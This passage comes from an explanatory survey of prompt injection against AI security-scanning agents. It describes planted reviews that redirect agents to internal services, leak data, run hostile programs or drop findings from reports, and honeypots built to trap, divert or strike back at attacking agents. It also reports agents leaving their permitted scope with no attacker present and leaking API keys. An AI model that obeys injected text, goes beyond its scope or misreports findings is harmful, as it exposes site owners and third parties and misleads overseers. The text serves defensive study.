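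Syros and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, all now old. GPT-4o often abandoned attacks that involved openly destructive actions such as deletion. This might protect a scanner less, because many harmful requests resemble ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues used newer models in their shopping tests, and they note that a plainly written instruction in a review can be enough to redirect an agent. The two studies used different sites and aims, so comparing their rates cannot establish whether newer models are more resistant.

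### Injections on live sites

Injections are rare but already present on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for typical injection phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The search would have missed unusually worded injections, so the true number is probably higher. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387.

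Slightly more than half of these injections, 7,887, were in response headers. Another 7,216 were in response bodies, and 284 were in files that describe a site to automated visitors. People would not see most of them in a browser. Scanners routinely examine headers, but a tool that summarises the visible page might never receive them.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, contributors such as sellers and job advertisers placed 17.6%, and users who left comments placed only 1.8%. Commenters have rarely planted injections so far, although MUZZLE's results show that comments can work very well. Many of the operators were trying to keep automated visitors away or to detect them. More than half of the injections, 8,469, were meant to make a model produce corrupted or useless output. Only 157 were meant to make it run a harmful command, and 13 were meant to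 extract secrets. Khodayari and colleagues identified crawlers, search engines, customer-support systems and hiring software among the intended targets, but had no separate category for vulnerability scanners.

The researchers also tested such text in 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, probably because the structure showed that a passage was hidden or separate from the main text. A harness that strips pages down to save space may therefore make injections more effective. These low rates may not apply to scanners, because scanning can involve investigating strange strings and running commands, which summarising does not.

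Google searched Common Crawl for phrases used in prompt injection and found that most matches were harmless passages in research papers, security articles and teaching material on the subject. A guardrail that searches for the same phrases would tend to flag those pages by mistake. The study drew on an archive of two to three billion pages a month and excluded social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to influence search results or deter AI agents, and some malicious attacks, SecurityWeek reports. Google considered most of them unsophisticated, but its detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev.

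Security companies have found a few examples that are more dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten that Forcepoint collected from live sites. One was written to make a model credit a named consultant, and others to make it delete files, steal access keys or send a $5,000 payment. Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk, and an agent that can run commands a high-impact target. Most scanning agents are in the high-impact group because they need to run commands.

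Zscaler, another security company, found two campaigns in which attackers had also pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that one page imitated software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 key to fix an error. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models paid. The other campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service. Two models accepted the fake site as genuine when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. A scanning agent often has no trusted copy of its target for comparison.

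## How injected instructions change targets, actions and reports

Suppose the bookshop's owner orders another scan of the copy of the shop. To make the copy realistic, a programmer has filled it with the live shop's customer reviews. The agent runs on a machine in the back office, so it can reach the internal network and the internet. It can also log in to the dummy staff and customer accounts. Months earlier, a stranger posted a review that reads like a note to security testers.

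The agent logs in, lists the pages and opens the page with that review. Its history now contains both the note and the owner's instructions, and it treats the note as part of the test. It requests the stockroom printer's status page, which is outside the scope, and copies the contents into a contact form on a stranger's website. It then finds that one dummy customer can read the other's invoice, but leaves this out of the report because the note described shared invoices as intended. The owner receives a report with two minor findings and no mention of the printer or the outside site.

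In this run the injected text changed the agent's targets, actions and report. An attacker might want only one of these changes, and each depends on a different part of the agent's setup.

| What changes | Outcome | What the attacker gains | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The agent contacts an internal service | Access to a machine closed to outsiders | The agent's place in the network |
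| Target | The agent visits or attacks an outside site | Control over what it reads next, or an attack in the owner's name | Internet access |
| Target | The agent avoids a vulnerable page | A flaw that stays open | Freedom to choose what to test |
| Action | The agent alters accounts or content | Damage, or new access | An account with the right to make changes |
| Action | The agent discloses data | Passwords or customer records | Access to the data and a way to send it out |
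| Action | The agent runs a hostile program | Control of the operator's machine | Permission to run commands |
| Report | The agent omits, invents or regrades a finding, or stops early | A false picture of the site's security | The owner's reliance on the report |

### Changed targets

A stranger can write a review but cannot reach the stockroom printer. The scanner can do both, so it can act as a privileged go-between. PortSwigger compares this with cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. That site accepts the request because the visitor has permission to make it. In the newer attack, the scanner takes the browser's place and is more useful to the attacker because it can construct almost any request.

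PortSwigger's training material describes an attack on an internal service that combines three weaknesses. First, the scanner's model follows an instruction on the page. Second, the site's front-end server forwards each request to the destination named in it, without checking that the sender should have access. Third, the scanner runs inside the network, so it can reach machines that an outsider can't. The internal service's response then enters the agent's history, and the agent can post it where the attacker will see it.

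Students can try this on a working scanner in an online exercise, PortSwigger's *Lab*. They pass if they get the scanner to delete another user's account through the internal network. The exercise shows that such an attack is possible but does not measure how often it would succeed. PortSwigger built the site to be vulnerable and warns that the live model is unpredictable, so students may need to reword their text or repeat the scan.

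An attacker can also draw the agent to an outside site. If the stranger from the bookshop owns that site, he controls every page the agent reads there instead of a single review. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this redirection in *Mind the Web*, using a mock travel site where visitors could leave comments. They asked OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, to work on the site's content. A comment falsely claimed that the page was out of date and linked to a replacement, and Operator left the travel site for BBC News.

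How an agent reaches a hostile site may affect whether it gives the site private data. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Computer Use agent a credit card number and tested it with a website for an invented refrigerator. When the agent arrived through a Reddit post, it gave the site the card number in 10 of 10 trials. When the researchers gave it the site's address directly, it never gave the site the number. They concluded that the attack depended on the agent's trust in established platforms. However, the Reddit post also contained an instruction to complete the task on the hostile site, which may account for some of the difference.

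If trusting its starting point makes an agent more vulnerable to injection, a scanning agent is at risk because its owner has told it to study the site that contains the injection. Li and colleagues began these trials with the agent already on the hostile post, so their results don't account for the chance that a browsing agent would never find it. A thorough scanning agent is less likely to miss such a post because it reads as many pages as it can.

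An attacker may want the agent to attack an outside site as well as visit it. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) points out that someone who takes over an offensive agent can turn it on its owner or on an unrelated third party, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible. If the bookshop's agent attacked the payment company, the company's logs would show the shop's network address, not the stranger's. The paper bases this argument on what such agents can do and does not report how often it happens.

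An attacker needs no privileges to steer the agent away from a vulnerable page. An intruder who already uses the invoice flaw might only want the agent to use up its budget on other pages. Shapira and colleagues showed an extreme version with OpenOperator, another browsing agent. Text in an image led it to expect more content after a refresh, and it kept refreshing the page for several minutes until it crashed. A scan that wasted an hour on harmless pages would be much harder to notice, since agents also fixate on the wrong pages without being misled.

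### Changed actions

An agent can normally alter only what its account has permission to alter. A scanner with an administrator's account could delete users, while one with a dummy customer account could do only what a customer can, unless it exploited a flaw to gain more access. Such an exploit is quite possible, because the agent's job is to find these flaws.

Many browsing agents ask for confirmation before they change anything, but this protection depends on how the user phrases the task. Shapira and colleagues logged Operator in to their travel site, told it the user would be away, and asked it to summarise a page and handle everything. It posted an embarrassing comment in the user's name. They found it much harder to make Operator post without asking when the task did not tell it to work alone. A site owner who leaves a long scan running unattended gives the agent much the same instruction.

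Disclosure requires access to the data and a way to get it to the attacker. In PortSwigger's scenario, the scanner reads a restricted settings page during its normal work, and a product review then leads it to post the contents through a public form. This would work on the live bookshop, where the attacker could return and read the post. Scanning a copy that the public cannot open would block this route, but an agent with internet access could still send the data to an outside site.

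Shapira and colleagues also got Browser Use, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to read a system file there and submit it to their server. They repeated several attacks 20 times for each combination of attack and model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Type of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Redirecting the agent or stopping it from working | 90–100% |
| Stealing a file or posting on social media | 80–100% |

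The researchers sometimes reworded an injection before it worked on a given model, so the rates describe already refined attacks. The models are also old. Still, the theft of a local file didn't require a flaw in the website or the browser. The agent had permission to read files and submit forms, and the injected text led it to combine the two.

An agent with permission to run programs also puts its operator's machine at risk. Li and colleagues asked Computer Use to install a VPN, a program for private network connections. In all 10 trials, the agent followed a Reddit post to a deliberately suspicious download page, then downloaded and ran the file. The user's request involved running a download, so the agent's mistake was to trust the source. Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, because an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about once in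 every 20 sets of trials. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning demonstrated the same danger for a scanning agent in their experiment on CAI.

### Changed reports

An attacker can cause a false report even if the agent can only read the page. If the owner had confined the bookshop's agent to the copy, blocked its internet access and removed every tool except one for fetching pages, the note could still have led it to leave out the invoice flaw.

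The evidence on falsified scan reports is mostly indirect. It comes from experiments on browsing agents, programs that review source code, and scanning agents that received altered responses instead of injected instructions.

A false explanation in a code comment can make a source-code reviewer drop a real finding. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested four reviewers on 125 functions that each contained a serious programming error. When a reviewer correctly found the error, they added a comment falsely claiming that something elsewhere in the program made the code safe. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the error remained. The reviewers reversed between 91.2% and 100% of their correct verdicts.

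A language model wrote the comments in ten styles and revised them for up to five rounds, reading the reviewer's explanation after each attempt. The attack counted as successful if any style worked. With so many attempts, chance might account for some of the reversals if a reviewer's verdicts vary from run to run. Short, plain notes reversed 32% of verdicts at the first attempt. This result is closer to what the bookshop's stranger could achieve, since he would not normally see the scanner's reasoning, although even these notes drew on the reviewer's original explanation.

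A more recent model was also vulnerable. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, tested RepoAudit, an open-source code reviewer, with GPT-6 Astra. In one of three runs, a planted comment about safety caused the tool to drop a real finding. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate.

Unlike these reviewers, a website scanner can test claims about how the site behaves. If a review claimed that customers could not open each other's invoices, the agent could check by requesting another customer's invoice. But it cannot test claims about what the owner intended, so a note that describes shared invoices as a deliberate feature is more dangerous than one that denies they are shared.

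*ATOBench* comes closer to measuring a misled website scan. It ran penetration-testing agents with five models, including GPT-5.5, against a deliberately insecure mock shop in 225 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair the agent received the shop's real responses, and in the other a program changed certain responses before they reached the agent. The shop itself stayed vulnerable, and some unaltered responses could still reveal each flaw. A finding counted only if the agent had obtained evidence of the flaw, reported the flaw, and made a claim that its own log supported.

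| Flaw | What the altered responses showed | Supported findings, real responses | Supported findings, altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A successful attack looked like a failed login or an empty search | 44.0% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The basket seemed to belong to the agent's own account | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Password data in a login token | The data was missing | 84.0% | 58.7% |

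The deception had little effect with the basket flaw, which closely resembles the bookshop's invoice flaw. That may be because the program altered only the first two attempts to read the basket and one login token, whereas it altered every response that matched its SQL injection rules. The table therefore cannot show whether agents are worse at resisting deception about SQL injection or worse at resisting deception that never stops.

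The misled agents kept trying. In the SQL injection runs, they took a median of 14 more actions than their counterparts, many of them repeats. Agents tried a different approach in 19 of 75 runs, and none recovered proof of the flaw. Doubling the time limit in another 18 pairs did not help. An owner who judged a scan by its number of requests might think the misled run was more thorough.

The altered responses contained no instructions, so these results do not give a success rate for prompt injection, and a filter that looked for injected instructions would find none. Someone who controlled the server could carry out this attack without the agent obeying anything, but a customer who can only write reviews could not.

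An attacker might instead add a false finding, to waste the owner's time or prompt a harmful "repair". Shapira and colleagues showed that injected text can make an agent invent its results. After reading a comment on their travel site that described the visible content as just a layout test, Operator summarised unrelated information about New York. In a scan, a validator could reject an invented flaw if it failed to reproduce the effect, but it cannot catch an omission because it checks only the findings that an agent submits.

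A changed severity rating is harder to notice than either. *On Task, Off Track* describes attacks that preserve most of a correct answer but alter one material fact. The bookshop's report might describe the invoice flaw accurately and include the right request as evidence, but rate the flaw "low" instead of "high", so the owner would probably repair it last.

Text planted in code could keep a finding out of the main report of at least one existing tool. The security company Trail of Bits publishes instructions for a model that reviews Rust programs. According to Evron, the model lowers the severity of certain findings by one level if it accepts a programmer's written claim that the code is safe. A finding that falls below the user's chosen level is left out of the main report, although other output files still list it. Evron read these rules in the tool's source and did not measure how often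 the model would accept a false claim.

The agent may also declare the scan complete too early. Shapira and colleagues list this among their nine types of attack, in which injected text claims that an error has occurred or that the task is finished. The attacker needs no account or special access. The resulting empty report can look like good news, but Evron points out that an empty report may mean that the code is safe, that the model examined the flaw and missed it, or that the flaw never reached the model or was dropped afterwards. An agent that stopped at the book pages would never have examined the invoices, but the owner would see the same empty report as if it had examined them and found nothing.

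### Measuring attributable redirection

Scanning agents sometimes leave their scope when nobody has injected anything. A count of stray requests in scans with injected text therefore overstates what the injection did. To correct for this, researchers can run the same scan with and without the text and subtract:

D = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the share of runs with injected text in which the agent leaves its scope, p₀ is the share without it, and D is the attributable redirection. Suppose the bookshop's agent leaves its scope in 30 of 100 runs with the stranger's review and in 6 of 100 runs without it. Then

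D = 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24

or 24 percentage points. With only 100 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 14 to 34 points. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) includes runs without an injection for the same reason, to establish how often its test would report an attack where there was none. For the bookshop, a good comparison would replace the hostile review with a harmless one of similar length, so that the pages differed as little as possible.

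The baseline can be much higher than 6%. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 web security tasks that they could complete only by going out of scope. Even without an attacker, the models broke the rules in 13% to 66% of runs. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an agent usually has a permitted way to finish. They also vary so much between models that one model's baseline does not reliably predict another's. If an agent already strayed in 66% of runs, an injection that raised the figure to 70% would have added only four percentage points.

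The result also depends on how researchers detect stray requests. In *ScopeBench*, a secret string in the agent's answer proved 227 violations. A second model read the logs of the other runs and flagged 331 more, including cases where an agent tried a forbidden address and got nothing. Checking only the final answers would have missed most of the violations.

In an audit by a human expert, the second model caught every violation but also wrongly flagged an estimated 9.5% of the clean runs it assessed. If it made errors at those rates on the bookshop's runs, it would report violations in about 36.7% of runs with the review and 14.9% without it, instead of the true 30% and 6%. The difference would be 21.7 points, fairly close to the true 24, because false alarms raise both rates and subtraction removes much of the error.

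Researchers can apply the same method to reports by counting missing findings instead of stray requests. In *ATOBench*, supported findings of SQL injection were 44 points lower with altered responses than with real ones (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 54.7 points).

Attributable redirection describes a group of runs and cannot identify the cause of any one of them. Of the 30 runs that strayed with the review present, about six might have strayed anyway, but the calculation does not show which six. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) applies a stricter test to individual cases, counting an attack as successful only if the log shows that the agent encountered the injection and that the injection led to the outcome the attacker wanted. A difference from a harmless run is not enough. For the bookshop, a request to the payment company would be weak evidence of an injection because the checkout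 page also links there, while a request to an address that appeared only in the stranger's review would be much stronger.

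## Planting instructions to stop hostile scanners

An intruder's scanning agent reads whatever the bookshop's server sends back, so planted text can mislead it just as it can mislead the owner's agent. The owner can put instructions or false information where an intruding agent will find them. Defenders have tried this with four aims:

- Detection: the text draws a response that an ordinary attack program would not give, which tells the owner that an agent may be at work.
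- Delay: the agent spends time and money on something useless, such as exploring an endless set of folders.
- Diversion: the agent attacks a decoy instead of the real shop.
- Striking back: the agent does something that harms its operator, such as giving the shop's owner control of the machine it runs on.

Most of these defences use a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts, observes or delays intruders. Designers of honeypots assume that an honest visitor has no reason to break into a decoy. Three projects added prompt injection to honeypots in the second half of 2024.

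### Detecting agents on a public honeypot

Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put vulnerable-looking servers on ten internet addresses in various countries to find out how many attackers were agents. The servers offered remote login over SSH. The researchers planted instructions in the greeting, the output of common commands and some files.

Reworr and Volkov identified agents by whether a visitor could answer a question written in English and how quickly it replied. Ordinary attack programs can't answer such a question, so a sensible answer suggests a language model or a person. A person needs several seconds to read and type, while the GPT-4o agents they tried in the laboratory typically replied within 1.7 seconds. A visitor that answers both sensibly and quickly is therefore probably an agent. Speed alone is weak evidence, because most ordinary attack programs were just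 as fast.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, or roughly one per million. All eight had responded to the planted text. But at least one often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person. The count may also be too low, since an agent that ignored the instructions would have looked like an ordinary program. The trial ended more than a year before ARTEX appeared, so it does not show how common such agents are now.

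### Service banners and Mantis

In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) planted text in a service's banner, which an agent reads during its first scan. The agents used Llama 405B, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o. Heckel ran three trials with each model and each type of text, then repeated the trials after warning the agent that its scan results might contain an injection.

| Planted text | Successes without a warning | Successes with a warning |
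|---|---|---|
| An appeal to stop the attack | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A direct command | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| A pointer to a fake attack tool | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Once warned, GPT-4o rejected the direct command every time, but the fake tool still deceived it in all three trials. Llama tended to inspect the tool first and run out of steps. Three trials per model are too few to estimate rates, but GPT-4o's results suggest that a trap is more likely to work when it looks like part of the agent's task.

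A banner also reaches every scanner that visits, including those with permission. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried to avoid this with Mantis, a set of decoy services that runs beside the real ones. One decoy is a file server that accepts logins without a password, and another is a web login page with a deliberate SQL injection flaw. Hidden text in a decoy's banner can advertise its weakness, but Mantis sends its instructions only after a visitor has broken in, which Pasquini and colleagues treat as evidence of hostile intent. They also found that an agent was easier to steer once it had made some progress. People who view the decoy in a browser or terminal don't see the instructions.

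Mantis can then delay the agent by sending it to a tarpit, in this case a fake file system that creates new folders as fast as the agent opens them. Mantis can also counterattack by getting the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the agent's machine.

The researchers tested three agents against three beginner-level machines from HackTheBox, a company that hosts hacking exercises, with ten runs of each combination. Without a defence, the agents broke into the machines in six to ten of every ten runs. With Mantis, they did so in less than 3% of runs. Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of runs, meaning that the agent both missed the real flaw and fell into the trap. The next table shows results for PentestGPTAuto, the strongest of the three agents, with the file-server decoy. Each figure covers 30 runs.

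| Model driving the agent | Defender took control of the agent's machine | Tarpit held the agent to the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 29 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27 | 27 |

The web decoy was less reliable. Mantis used it to strike back at the same agent and succeeded in 28 of 30 runs with GPT-4o and 24 of 30 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agents often made a mistake in their first SQL injection, and some then abandoned the decoy for the real flaw.

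Using easy machines made the test harder for Mantis, because the agent could exploit a real flaw within a few steps instead of pursuing the decoy. On two harder machines, PentestGPTAuto failed every time even without a defence, so runs there could not show whether Mantis had stopped an attack.

The tarpit also raised the attacker's costs, because companies that sell access to models charge by the amount of text, and longer lists of folders added more of it. Agents that kept feeding their recent history back to the model cost the most to run, while those that summarised or shortened it cost less. Pasquini and colleagues never saw an agent try to leave the tarpit, although a person would soon have become suspicious of thousands of folders.

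### Why explicit commands lost their force

Heckel predicted that progress against prompt injection would weaken the simpler defences of this kind. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Say Shibboleth* when they tried to identify the model behind an attacking agent.

The experiment used a decoy server to compare two ways of asking an agent for its model's name. In some versions, the server's text contained a widely published injection that told the agent to report the name. Another version required the name as one field of an ordinary connection request, and released passwords and keys only to a client that had filled it in. The experiment tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

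The required field obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injection obtained it in none of 30. Agents responded to the injection 27 times, but they sent blanks, placeholders or the name of a different model. The injection also exposed the decoy. In the 21 injection runs that the researchers could judge fairly, every agent recognised a prompt injection during the attack, and 12 went on to describe the server as a honeypot or trap. No agent treated the required field as hostile during the attack.

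A newly written injection might work better for a time, because developers may have trained their models on the published one. But Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues expect that anyone who kept improving such an injection would end up with something like the required field. An attacking agent has to fill in forms, try the passwords it finds and rely on much of what the server returns, even if its model has learned to reject commands from an unfamiliar server. Later defences therefore use requirements and false evidence more than commands.

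### Identifying the model and its harness

The same researchers built several decoys on this principle and tested them with 15 models. The names that agents declared correctly identified the model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Two of the decoys also made agents write short texts, such as a note explaining a change to a system. A program compared the letter patterns in these texts with samples from known models. This comparison alone identified the right model in 36% to 54% of runs, while random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Using the declared name when it was plausible, and the writing otherwise, raised accuracy to between 90% and 92%.

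Another decoy correctly identified which of four harnesses a scanner was using in 92% of runs. Harnesses differ in how they hide passwords from the model, how long they let a slow command run, and whether they send several requests at once. To detect these differences, the decoy leaked passwords of different kinds, answered some requests very slowly, and recorded what the scanner sent back.

An operator can tell an agent to lie about its model. In a test with six models, agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. Accuracy in identifying the model fell from 95% to 8% when based on declared names, but only from 81% to 77% when based on writing. The researchers proposed trusting a declared name only if they already held writing samples from that model, which raised overall accuracy against lying agents from 8% to 79%. This worked because they held no samples from the three models that the agents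 falsely named. An operator who chose the name of a model in the collection would get past the rule.

Even correctly identifying the software does not reveal who is using it, because an honest tester and an intruder may well use the same model and harness. The identification could still help a defender connect several attacks or choose a suitable decoy.

### Diverting agents with false evidence

Suppose the bookshop's owner leaves a fake staff password in a file that no ordinary page links to. An intruding agent that finds the file needs no instruction to try the password. When the agent tries it, the owner learns that someone has been searching the site, and can send the agent to a fake staff area.

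*AgentSnare* (2026) describes a system that builds such an imitation during the attack. A trained model creates each fake file or service to fit the agent's latest request and what the agent has already seen, and the system checks that it is consistent with earlier ones. The tests paired four attacker models with 15 web applications from CVE-Bench and allowed three attempts for each of the 60 pairings. No agent verifiably exploited a real target. The system scored 49.9% on the paper's own measure of delay. The absence of verified exploits is most informative for pairings in which the agent would have succeeded without the defence, and early agents failed at most CVE-Bench tasks even with no such defence in place.

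*AgentTrap* (2026) reported a smaller effect. Its test site had one address with a real SQL injection flaw and another that the defenders used to return a series of false responses. The share of attacks that succeeded against the real flaw fell from 95.8% to 79.2%. The system also tried to obtain the agent's API key, the secret code that gives it access to a paid model, and succeeded in 18.8% of runs.

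All the captured keys came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent. CAI's instructions tell the model to check responses for malicious content, but the model still revealed the key when the request looked like a normal part of the exploit. This adds to the doubts about the guardrails that CAI's developers tested. Among the other agents, some models recognised the trick and refused, and in one case the attack tools ran in a separate environment that had no access to the key.

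Agents could still reach the real flaw in both systems, so the site was safe only while they preferred the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that removes the choice between the two. Before the site opens, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents read its source code. One lists up to ten places where an attack is likely, and the other designs decoy pages, hints that lead to them and fake passwords. Planning took a median of 7 to 16 minutes and cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application.

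While the site is running, ordinary code watches each visitor. It marks a visitor as a suspect if they send an input that looks like an attack or a burst of requests for missing pages. It confirms the visitor as an attacker if they open a decoy, use a fake password or send an attack to one of the predicted places. The code then sends all new requests from that visitor to an isolated copy of the site, where the attack may work but reaches only the copy's data.

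Roh and colleagues tested the defence against an agent driven by Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each task once with the defence and once without.

| Attacker and tasks | Real site compromised, no defence | Real site compromised, with defence | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
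| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Only 31 of the 40 defended ARTEX runs on CVE-Bench were valid. Across both sets, there were 30 tasks that ARTEX had completed without the defence and that also had a valid defended run. It compromised the real site in none of them. If q is the true rate of compromise on such tasks, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval satisfies

(1 − q)³⁰ = 0.025

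which gives q ≈ 0.116. The defence could therefore still fail on up to about 12% of similar tasks. An attacker that expected the decoys might do better than that.

The code usually confirmed ARTEX as an attacker within five or six requests, in less than half a minute. But the planning agent had predicted the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for CVE-Bench. In the other 17, the defence depended on the attacker opening a decoy or attacking another predicted place first. In one run ARTEX sent 31,409 requests before it opened a decoy, but they did no harm because they all went to a page that didn't exist.

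The bookshop's invoice flaw could be harder to protect. A request for the next invoice number doesn't look like an attack, so an agent that tried it early might read another customer's invoice before the code had any basis for flagging the agent.

The defence also corrupted the intruder's results. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, including 20 in which it had no working exploit. In five of those 30 runs, the same report called something else a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

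### Honest visitors and short-lived tricks

*Optional Traps* (2026) reports that a harmless language-model client also acted on the bait. A harmless agent may try a password or follow a hint just because it looks useful, so breaking into a decoy is weaker evidence of hostile intent than it was when only people and simple programs visited.

The bookshop's owner can leave the decoys out of the copy that his own agent scans, but bug-bounty researchers test the live shop, and he can't tell them all about the decoys without also telling intruders. A researcher's agent might then report a fake password, wasting both the researcher's and the owner's time. If the agent got stuck in a tarpit, the researcher would also pay for the wasted work.

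Customers could also be harmed. If Roh and colleagues' code wrongly confirmed a customer as an attacker, the customer would stay on the copy, where an order would never reach the shop. They tested for this with a program that followed links on the site. In 117 runs, the code marked the program as a suspect twice, both times because of broken links on one application, and never confirmed it as an attacker. But the program didn't log in, search or upload anything, and those activities are the most likely to cause a false alarm. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way of releasing visitors.

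A site owner might also get the same protection by repairing the site. In *Optional Traps*, an agent bypassed optional decoys and exploited a genuine leak. Closing the leak stopped the theft equally well with or without bait in its place. The bait's advantage was a reliable alarm, which let the defenders cancel the attacker's access within a few hundred milliseconds. Roh and colleagues did not compare their isolated copy with blocking the visitors they had confirmed, so their results can't show that deception is better than blocking.

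Deception also becomes less effective as attackers learn about it. Mantis succeeded against models from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones are better at spotting planted commands. Operators can also prompt agents to recognise decoys. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues report that this raised one agent's success at identifying open-source honeypots from 19% to 97%. They propose having agents continually design and test new decoys. An imperfect decoy can still be useful if it forces attackers to put a person back in charge of each agent, because they then can't attack as many sites at once.

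### The ethics and law of striking back

Detection, delay and diversion mostly affect what the shop's own server sends to a visitor, but striking back means entering someone else's computer. Computer-misuse laws make an intruder's scan an offence because he lacks permission, and the shop has no permission to enter his machine either. A private owner who used Mantis to strike back could therefore commit the same kind of offence as the intruder.

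Arguing that the intruder's own agent chose to run the program would be a weak defence for the owner, because criminals who send malicious attachments also rely on their victims to open them. Taking an API key, as *AgentTrap* did in its sandbox, raises a similar problem even though the defender never enters the intruder's machine, because using the key would mean using an account without its owner's permission.

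The machine may not belong to the intruder, either. Attackers can rent or hijack computers, or use stolen keys, so the damage could fall on a cloud company or another victim. A hostile request can also come from an agent whose operator meant no harm. If a stranger's review had redirected the bookshop's agent to the payment company, a counterattack would have hit the bookshop. When Claude broke into real companies during misconfigured tests, a counterattack might have hit the firm that ran the tests.

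Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge these ethical and legal concerns and ran their experiments only on isolated machines. They also point out that a careful attacker can run the agent in a closed environment, where a counterattack achieves little. Counterattacks would therefore work best against careless operators and hijacked machines, where the risk of harming an innocent owner is greatest.

Heckel imagined the authorities, not the site's owner, using the connection to shut down the attacker's machine. Police may have legal powers a shop lacks, but they would still need to establish whose machine it was. The bookshop's owner can avoid the problem by keeping the logs and reporting the attack to the police and the company that hosts the attacking machine.

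## Limiting what a redirected scanner can do

The bookshop's owner can set traps for an intruder's agent, but his own agent still has to read what strangers have written on the shop. Suppose it follows a planted instruction only 1% of the time. If each of n planted texts succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 200,

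P = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A stranger who posted 200 reviews would therefore have about an 87% chance of redirecting the agent at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. If the stranger posted 200 copies of one review and the agent treated every copy alike, his chance of success would still be 1%. If he could see which reviews failed and rewrite them, he might succeed more often than the formula predicts. Either way, a low success rate per attempt is weak evidence that a whole scan is safe.

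Some defences make the agent less likely to follow planted text, and others limit the damage when it does. The owner needs both kinds.

### Training models to resist

In adversarial training, a developer runs automated attacks on a model, keeps the injections that work, and trains the model to complete the user's task in spite of them. One common reward is

r = U(1 − I)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if it carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. An agent that stops working whenever a page looks suspicious scores 0, as does an agent that obeys the injection.

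Training a model on more successful attacks does not necessarily make it safer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack tools on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith collected 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. But under the strongest of three new attacks, the model trained on PISmith's collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the model trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons.

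*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an attacker of the same name, reports that leading defences remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks across 13 benchmarks. For both tools, He and colleagues suspect that the attacks mostly reworded a few strategies, so the model learned to resist those and little else.

The PIPETTE system gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful injection uses a new strategy. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's goal. The agent may use data from a page to pursue that goal but may not adopt a new goal from the page.

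He and colleagues tested the trained agents with a search that rewrote its injections up to 248 times per task, using the results of earlier attempts. The table shows the share of 40 tasks on which the search eventually succeeded.

| Model | Without added training | With an earlier training method | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% | 5% |
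| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Not tested | 10% |

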